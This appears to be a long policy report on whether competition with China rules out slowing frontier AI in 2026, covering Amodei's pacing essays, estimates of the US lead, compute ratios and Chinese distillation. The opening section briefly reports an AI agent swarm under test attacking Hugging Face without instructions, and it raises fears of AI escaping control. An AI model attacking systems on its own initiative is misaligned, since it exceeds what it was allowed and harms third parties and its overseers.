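# Does competition with China rule out slowing AI development? The argument, and the charge that it is xenophobic

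## The dispute and the argument set out in steps

The question of whether competition with China rules out slowing AI development became pressing in American policy in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies began to ask for a slower pace. Many officials and some executives argue that a slowdown would let China take the lead, and that Chinese espionage would help it do so. Critics answer that describing AI development as a race between nations revives the Cold War, feeds hostility to Chinese people and profits the companies that promote this view.

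The dispute took its present form over three days in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking his own industry to slow down (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI systems had been doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. Second, a swarm of AI agents under test at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions to do so. He thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

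He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The essay also limited how far America should slow. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, it said that companies in democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world." He therefore asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to act against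 smuggling.

President Donald Trump refused the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He said some regulation might be necessary but did not name any. On Monday he called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Beijing also rejected the essay, and the state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

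Amodei and Trump disagree less about China than this exchange suggests. Both think that a Chinese lead would be very bad and that America should stay ahead. They disagree about whether to give up some of America's lead for the sake of safety, which Amodei supports and Trump opposes.

### The terms

A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable AI systems improve. *Pacing* is a kind of slowdown in which companies keep developing their best systems, but more slowly than they could. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A *pause* temporarily stops the training of the most capable models, or AI research itself.

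The *frontier* means the most capable AI models at a given time, and also the companies that build them. *Compute* is the computing power available to train, test and run AI models, and in practice it comes from specialised chips housed together by the hundred thousand. The *lead* is the number of months between the best American models reaching a level of capability and the best Chinese models reaching it.

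Much of the dispute comes from switching between these terms. An objection that is fair against a two-year pause by the United States alone may not apply to a six-week delay, or to a pause that China joins. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one. Even Pause AI, a campaign group at the far end of the movement, primarily asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

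### How the argument developed

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan with the stated aim of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Americans who speak of a race often start from that document. The plan set out China's ambition, but the argument against slowing down also required a proposal to slow down.

In March 2023, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Prasad and Welch replied in *AI Race* with an early version of today's argument against slowing down. They distinguished a definite race, such as a marathon, which has a finishing line and a permanent winner, from an indefinite one, such as the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914, where each side can always build more ships and must never fall behind. They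 argued that AI is an indefinite race, and that even a short Chinese advantage might tempt Xi Jinping to move against Taiwan before the chance passed. They said America should extend its lead unless fears for human survival became overwhelming, a condition that later versions of the argument tend to drop.

Amodei also thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense for another reason. The models of that time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra months.

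In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones, at least in some respects, at lower cost. Amodei concluded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that limits on selling advanced chips to China had become more important. That July the White House issued *America's AI Action Plan*, which The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes as a blueprint for speeding up innovation while reducing federal scrutiny.

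Amodei made the argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, when he said AI companies could not slow down because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". The Observer reported the remark, along with the milder view of Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that slowing down "would require some coordination".

The mood inside the companies had changed by July, when more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, note that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wanted the option to slow down and the tools to do so, rather than an immediate slowdown.

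Eight months after saying at Davos that companies could not slow down, Amodei told them that they must. His view of China had not changed, but he now judged the danger of developing AI at full speed to be greater. Prasad and Welch had included a similar condition in their argument three years earlier.

### The second essay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. His outline has five parts:

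- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model, including models that they use only internally.
- Government agencies, or testers licensed by them, would examine frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block a release or even a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before it used a new model to help build the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
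- Companies could not pass set levels of capability until their safety and security measures matched.

The last item settles whether to cap the compute that companies devote to making models more capable, an option Amodei considered in the September essay but left open. According to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap would only slow it down.

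Anthropic applied some of this to itself. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on later models for 14 days, except for safety research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in the essay that six weeks was a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

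In September he hoped that slowing down might give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But if America may slow down only by the size of its lead, and by those figures the lead is rarely more than a year, then America acting alone could gain about a year at best, and would use up its lead to do so. Any more time would have to come from a larger lead or from China slowing down too. That explains why he calls for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, a combination that many readers found contradictory.

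### The five premises

People who say that America cannot slow AI development because of China seldom spell out the whole argument, which rests on five premises.

1. China is close behind.
2. China would keep its speed if America slowed.
3. Chinese spies would remove whatever margin remained.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks that a slowdown reduces.
5. No agreement could bind Beijing to slow down as well.

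Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is one version of the first premise. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a narrower range of about six to seven months.

ChinaTalk also describes the second premise as a common intuition, and disputes it. Chinese laboratories gain a good deal from following American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. With less to follow, they might slow down too.

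A little arithmetic shows how much turns on this. Measure progress in months of work at full speed, and suppose that both countries normally advance equally fast. Let L be the American lead, T the length of the slowdown in months, r the fraction of full speed at which American companies run during it, and c the fraction at which Chinese companies run. At the end the gap is

L − (c − r) × T.

If America has a seven-month lead and develops AI at half speed for a year, how much of the lead it keeps depends on China's speed. If China continues at full speed, America keeps one month. If China slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, America keeps four months. If China also slows to half speed, America keeps all seven. These numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who says that a slowdown "would lose the lead" is assuming values for the size of the lead, the degree and length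 of the slowdown, and China's response, usually without stating them.

The third premise concerns secrecy. A spy would most want a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone who copies the file has the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series, that China had a clear path to being competitive at least until American laboratories drastically improved their security. If he was right, a nominal lead of seven months could be worth much less in practice.

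Amodei gives two grounds for the fourth premise. Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they avoided those risks, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who agrees that America should keep up with China, thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. He asks what the lead would be in, since a country can be ahead in model quality and behind in factories, energy or robots. He also finds it inconsistent that Amodei fears advanced AI will escape its makers' control but assumes the same systems will obey the Chinese state. Because the premise is a comparison, describing the dangers of Chinese power is not enough to establish it. It also depends on how likely a catastrophe is at full speed and how much a slowdown would lower the odds.

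The fifth premise rules out a joint slowdown. The argument needs it because if both countries slowed together, America would lose nothing even if the first four premises were true. John Strand, a security specialist quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, said that slowing down works only if each side believes that the other will do it too. Amodei himself wants governments to try to coordinate while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

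The argument depends on some premises more than others. If the second were false, America could slow on its own and stay ahead. If the fourth were false, slowing would be worth losing the lead. If the fifth were false, the two countries could slow together. The first and third affect the size of the usable margin, so they determine how long a one-sided slowdown could last more than whether one is possible.

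### Three meanings of "unrealistic"

Opponents of a slowdown often call it unrealistic, and the word covers three separate claims.

It can mean *politically impossible*, in that the people with the power to order a slowdown will not do so. The evidence for this in the autumn of 2026 is strong. The Straits Times lists a president who called the warnings a hoax, a Congress with no firm plan and a Chinese government that had rejected any suggestion of a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto concluded from the two governments' refusals that a slowdown "ain't happening". But political evidence goes out of date quickly. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Parekh reports that their senators are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

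It can also mean *strategically self-defeating*: America could slow down, but would end up less safe. Evidence for this has to be about the size of the lead, the behaviour of Chinese laboratories and the balance of dangers, which are the subjects of the first four premises. Trump's refusal to slow down is not further evidence. He refuses because he believes that slowing down would forfeit the lead, so citing his refusal to support that belief is circular.

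The remaining meaning is *unenforceable*. The parties might promise to slow down, but nobody could tell whether they had. The difficulty lies in inspecting chips and data centres. It matters much more for a treaty with China than for an American law, because American officials can inspect American companies. An expert could think Chinese compliance is impossible to check and still favour a domestic law slowing AI development, if ChinaTalk is right that the United States could regulate on its own without losing its lead.

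Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable" makes two claims that are easily confused. The danger of authoritarian states building AI first supports only the second, and only if those states do not pause as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, presses Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

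The bluntest form of the claim, that nobody can slow down at all, is already false. Anthropic delayed a training run, and OpenAI has disclosed that it paused the training of its most capable models in September. Even David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and a fierce critic of Amodei's plan, told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The delay and the pause were short, voluntary steps by single firms, and Google kept releasing new models that autumn. A company that slows down alone falls behind its American rivals long before competition with China becomes a concern.

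### The counterargument

Critics of the arms-race framing, in which AI is a contest that one nation must win and the other lose, also make more than one claim.

Some critics object to the argument's Cold War narrative. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington raises the risk of a real conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

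Another claim is that the framing is xenophobic, meaning that it reflects prejudice and that talk of China as the enemy turns into suspicion of Chinese people, including the scientists and students who work in American AI. The newsletter ChinAI makes a different complaint in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which argues that American companies are too sure of their views on Beijing. Someone can be dogmatic about a government without being hostile to its people, and accurate statements can also spread that hostility.

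The third claim is about whose interests the framing serves. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says China has been used as an argument against breaking up big technology companies since at least 2019. But those who want to slow down have also been accused of self-interest. Sacks described Amodei's plan as a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms already in front. If a financial interest were enough to refute a position, it would refute both.

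None of the three claims directly contradicts any of the five premises. China could be six months behind and have active spies even if the people who say so stand to profit and their language does harm. The critics have a stronger case where a premise depends on trust or on how the other side reacts. An interested party's estimate of the lead is worth checking against someone else's. And if talk of victory convinces Beijing that Washington wants to dominate it, an agreement becomes harder to reach, which helps make the fifth premise true.

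## How far ahead the United States is

Of the five premises, the claim that China is close behind is the easiest to quantify. The most quoted estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. By its measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

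### Computing a lead in months

Epoch scores AI models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To build it, Epoch collects results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and fits a statistical model that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. To measure the American lead, Epoch takes each American model that set a record, finds the first Chinese model to equal its score, and counts the months between the two releases. The lead is the average of those counts.

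On Epoch AI's scale, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed it four months later with 145.3. The Qwen model also passed OpenAI's o1, which had scored 142.7 in December 2024, a lag of seven months. But DeepSeek's R1 had come within a point of o1 in May 2025. R1's margin of error runs up to 143.8, so it may have equaled o1, which would cut the lag to five months. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, while the strongest Chinese models of late 2025, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, all scored about 145. By December, more than seven months after o3's score, no Chinese model had matched it.

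The average has remained fairly accurate. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch report that put the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so the gap may have grown.

These figures all measure catching up that has already happened. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower still needs to reach today's frontier. Estimating it requires a forecast, but it is the gap that a slowdown would use up. If American companies stood still tomorrow, it is how long China would take to draw level.

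The backward-looking and forward-looking measures can differ a good deal. In July 2026 scaling01 put the best Chinese model about five months behind by the backward-looking measure. The forward-looking gap was 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. That figure comes from extending the Chinese trend line until it met the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April, and it assumes Chinese companies would keep improving at their recent rate.

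### What release dates and public tests hide

Epoch dates a model by its public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for some time first. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, according to scaling01. Chinese companies seem to rush their models out, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, which would raise it from seven months to nine. The adjustment is one analyst's judgement and not a measurement, but the lead is probably longer than the gap between release dates.

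Developers can also train for public benchmarks, or report only the ones on which their model does well. In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model looked about two months behind the American frontier. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on nine benchmarks it chose, two of which are not public. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5.

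CAISI assigns each AI model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

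A single benchmark can hide a difference of that size. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of only 2.7%. That figure calls for caution because a small difference in scores can mean a long delay, particularly on tests that are easy for both models.

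CAISI is not neutral. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI settled on its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a somewhat smaller gap in cyberattack skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the institute's finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. These figures come from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer when models had to carry out an extended attack on a simulated network.

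### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at front-end coding (building web pages) in tests by the evaluator Arena.

The remaining gap depended on the index. scaling01 found Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It was about five months behind on a preliminary Epoch score. Kimi K3 was strong on tests of agents and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Hard tasks count for more in Epoch's index, and on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

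Cyber tests showed a wider gap. A week after the announcement, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers may not be able to get the same performance from them.

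So the headline was right about web pages and wrong about most of what a security official would worry about.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That is a different measure from China's lag behind the United States. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, but OpenAI has published open models too, and Alibaba has kept some of its best ones closed. Tom's Hardware confuses the two measures when it forecasts that China could fall nine months behind, since its starting point is an estimate by Mozilla for open models in general.

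When the best open model is Chinese, the open-model figure is an upper limit on the Chinese gap, because the best Chinese model must be at least as good. Together with UK AISI's results, this suggests that the lead was shorter than usual in early 2026, although CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests otherwise. Most of the careful estimates fall between five and nine months.

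### Reconciling the compute ratios

America's advantage in compute looks much larger than its advantage in models. Compute limits how many experiments researchers can run, how large a model they can train and how many copies of it they can deploy.

Estimates of the US advantage vary widely. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, gives one ratio for the two countries and another for individual labs. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and Just Security cites one from the Federal Reserve. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares production. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a rough range at a conference in China, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

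| American compute per unit of Chinese compute | What the estimate compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 50 | AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours |
| 10 to 100 | American labs and Chinese labs | Lin, in eWeek |
| about 16 | top American labs and Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese rent abroad | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
| about 9 | the two countries | Parrack |
| about 5 | high-end compute that each country controls (2025) | Federal Reserve, in Just Security |
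| about 3.5 | one leading lab in each country | Parrack |

The first ratio compares output, but China has far more compute than it makes because it buys, rents and smuggles American chips. The Federal Reserve's figure is a year older than Parrack's and covers only high-end chips.

Parrack's two ratios are consistent if a few companies hold most of China's compute. Suppose America has 900 units and China has 100. An American lab with 12% of America's compute has 108 units. A Chinese lab with 3.5 times less has 31, nearly a third of China's total. The American lab also has more than all of China, which agrees with Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, which reports that individual American technology giants have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined.

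IFP's 16 to 1 is harder to fit in. Five American labs of that size would have 540 units between them, and a ratio of 16 would leave 34 for all the Chinese labs, of which the leading one already has 31. Either one Chinese company has nearly everything, or the two estimates compare different labs. The second explanation seems likelier. Chinese developers range from giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba to start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, said that the start-ups in particular are short of compute. OpenAI's advantage over ByteDance is presumably much smaller than its advantage over DeepSeek. (80,000 Hours presents 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries, which would contradict Parrack outright. ChinaTalk's account, which refers to labs, is more specific.)

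The choice of ratio matters because it changes how large a lead America should have. IFP used the past relationship between compute and capability to calculate that a 16 to 1 advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. By the same rule, 9 to 1 would give about ten months and 3.5 to 1 about six. A lead of seven months is therefore about what one would expect if 3.5 to 1 is right, but if IFP's ratio is right, China is doing much better than one would expect from its chips, and something else must be helping it, such as copying American models.

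Parrack focuses more on speed, estimating that with 3.5 times the compute, an American lab might do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. Speed increases less than compute because experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones, so researchers cannot run them all at once. On this estimate, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its own compute and spend the rest on safety, security or serving customers. Parrack concludes that America has room to pace its research because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had similarly argued a year earlier that near-equal models matter less if one side can run ten times as many AI workers.

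Parrack says pooling is one way this could fail. If Beijing made its companies put all 100 units in the example into one project, that project would nearly match the American lab's 108. *AI Futures Project's Why America Wins* assumed that China would centralise almost all its compute by 2027 and America hardly any, and still forecast that America would stay ahead. But that forecast concerns national totals, so it would do little to reassure a single company that was trying to slow down.

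### What could change the ratio

Export controls do much to keep the ratio high. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped it from selling them to China. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned selling China the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, put Chinese-made memory into only about 16% of its AI chips this year. For the rest it relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

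Chinese chips are improving but remain well behind. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 50 quadrillion when running models. The Nvidia chip also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. A company can make up for weak chips by using more of them. RAND estimated in 2025 that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910C, along with more electricity and harder engineering. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) wrote that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures, but they expected bottlenecks to keep it from overtaking.

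China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although its industry uses almost two-thirds of that. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, accepts that cheap power helps China run inefficient chips, but argues that power cannot replace the chips and memory China lacks. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person than America, but this seems irrelevant because a data centre needs a large local supply, not a high national average. The argument about chips is stronger, and holds as long as chips are scarcer than power.

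Meanwhile China gets most of its compute from American designs. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027, through several channels:

- **Legal sales.** In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its top chips. Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off, to protect its own chip industry. Chinese firms bought more than a million gaming and design graphics cards instead, which fall just under the export limits.
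- **Smuggling.** One network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. Enforcement can work, however. After Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.
- **Renting abroad.** This is the largest channel. ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented servers and fly home with it.

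In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to close the last channel by tightening its rules on how data centres rent capacity to Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases, and data centres in the region have spare capacity. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that on 16 November the American government said it would further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 included rented compute, so it should rise if the new rules hold.

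It is uncertain how much the US lead would grow under tighter controls. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that fully closing the loopholes would give America a lead of years rather than months. Anthropic says tighter controls could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called China "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips. Both companies stand to gain from the policies they recommend, since Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls would hold back and Nvidia would sell more chips.

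### Ahead in what?

China already leads in research publications, citations, patents and industrial robots, according to a Stanford finding quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. America produced more of the notable models, 50 to China's 30, and has far more private investment. China's open-weight models are popular around the world, and some are cheap to run. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

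China's six leading AI companies have not yet earned much from their popularity. 80,000 Hours puts their combined revenue at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

Some analysts think using AI in factories matters more than having the most advanced models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how this could work. Open models take less compute to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers can adopt them widely. Their factories then produce data that nobody else has, which developers can use to build better industrial AI. Controls on the chips used to train frontier models would do little to stop this. Chan also notes that China's national programmes aim mainly to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government.

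Qian doubts that Chinese strengths such as talent and data matter much to a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what American labs do. Developers in both countries train on much the same internet data, and the later stages of training, which increasingly drive progress, need specialised data that Chinese companies still buy from outside suppliers.

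One reasonable objection is that if frontier models improved more slowly, success might depend more on who used them best, and China's factories and robots would matter more. Factories take years to build and equip, so a slowdown of a few months would hardly make a difference, but one of several years could. Pacing of the kind Parrack proposes also leaves American companies free to deploy their existing models while it limits research, and they have about nine times China's compute to run them on.

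The answer also depends on what people fear. For someone who worries about cyberattacks, the relevant measure is the cyber tests, where America had a large lead over Kimi K3. Someone who worries about a long war might care more about robots, factories and electricity, which a slowdown at the frontier would leave roughly unchanged. On a trip to Washington, Qian kept hearing that America needed a bigger lead before it could be comfortable with pacing, but when Qian asked how big, nobody had a clear answer.

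## What Chinese AI would do if American labs slowed

How long America could slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, which is about seven months, and on how fast Chinese companies would advance in the meantime.

Under the earlier formula for the gap, L − (c − r) × T, China catches up after L ÷ (c − r) months. If America has a seven-month lead and moves at half speed (r = 0.5) while China moves at full speed (c = 1), that takes 7 ÷ 0.5, or 14 months. If China slows to three-quarters speed (c = 0.75), it takes 7 ÷ 0.25, or 28 months.

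Chinese models owe part of their ability to American AI, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. The homegrown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The American part includes distillation, training material bought from American suppliers, and the help Chinese engineers get from using American models in their work. If American models improved more slowly, only the homegrown part would carry on as before. People who say that America would lose its lead usually take c to be 1, as if American progress had no effect on Chinese progress.

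### How a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk calls this *drafting*, after the way cyclists ride close behind one another to save effort. Besides distilling, a follower can skip experiments that failed for the leader. It can buy the practice tasks and specialised data that American labs bought months earlier, and pay far less. It can also learn from blog posts, hire people who know the leader's methods, or steal its secrets.

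Sometimes knowing that a breakthrough is possible is enough for other labs to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, with labs putting their effort into repeating a breakthrough once another lab has made it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

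Suppose, as a simple model of drafting, that Chinese companies working entirely alone would be 14 months behind, and that drafting always halves the gap. They are then seven months behind today. If America drops to half speed, the gap that China would face alone shrinks by half a month each month, so the actual gap shrinks by a quarter of a month. China is therefore moving at three-quarters speed. In general, on this assumption, if America slows to a fraction r of full speed, China slows to c = (1 + r) ÷ 2.

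Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. If China only repeated each American advance seven months later, and American labs slowed to half speed, China would continue at full speed for seven months while it worked through the advances they made before slowing. That would halve the gap. China would then slow to half speed too, and stay behind by the equivalent of three and a half months of full-speed progress.

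With a seven-month lead and America at half speed, the three cases come out as follows:

| How Chinese companies make progress | Lead after 12 months | When China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| entirely by their own efforts | 1 month | after 14 months |
| drafting closes half the gap | 4 months | after 28 months |
| only by following America | 3.5 months | never |

No Chinese company fits the first or last row exactly. But the water-skier case includes a delay before the follower slows, which the middle row leaves out. Chinese companies would start with months of existing American work to absorb, so their dependence on drafting would slow them less in a short slowdown than in a long one.

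### What drafting is worth

The best-known estimate, from IFP, is that distillation cuts America's lead by about 6.5 months. IFP first calculated that compute alone should give America a lead of about 13 months, then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model to estimate that distillation removes about half of it. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole cuts the lead by somewhat more, because IFP counted only distillation.

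80,000 Hours says this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two figures match. On IFP's curve relating compute to capability, each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, so four times the chips is worth 6.5 months.

The estimate depends on the 16 to 1 compute ratio. Parrack's 3.5 to 1 would explain almost the whole lead without any drafting. But if the American lab does research 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack's figures suggest, its lead should grow every month, yet it has stayed around seven months. To keep up, the Chinese lab must be getting only about 53% (1 ÷ 1.9) of its progress from its own research and the rest from elsewhere. Drafting is the obvious candidate, though a more efficient Chinese lab would produce the same result. Half is a reasonable working figure, but not a precise one.

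The America First Policy Institute's hawkish *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats the steady lag between American and Chinese models as evidence of distillation. It argues that Chinese models keep appearing a few months after American ones because it takes that long to distil a model and release the result. But on IFP's curve, the lag would also be steady if the two countries' compute grew at the same rate.

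### The evidence on distillation

American companies now train many of their models' best skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times, this takes more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that distils can skip much of this trial and error by training its model on a finished model's solutions. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that distillation can improve a weak model, but weaker evidence that it can bring a strong model that is a few months behind up to the frontier.

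The known distillation campaigns have grown quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Toner (2026) told the Senate that this involved more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of those exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

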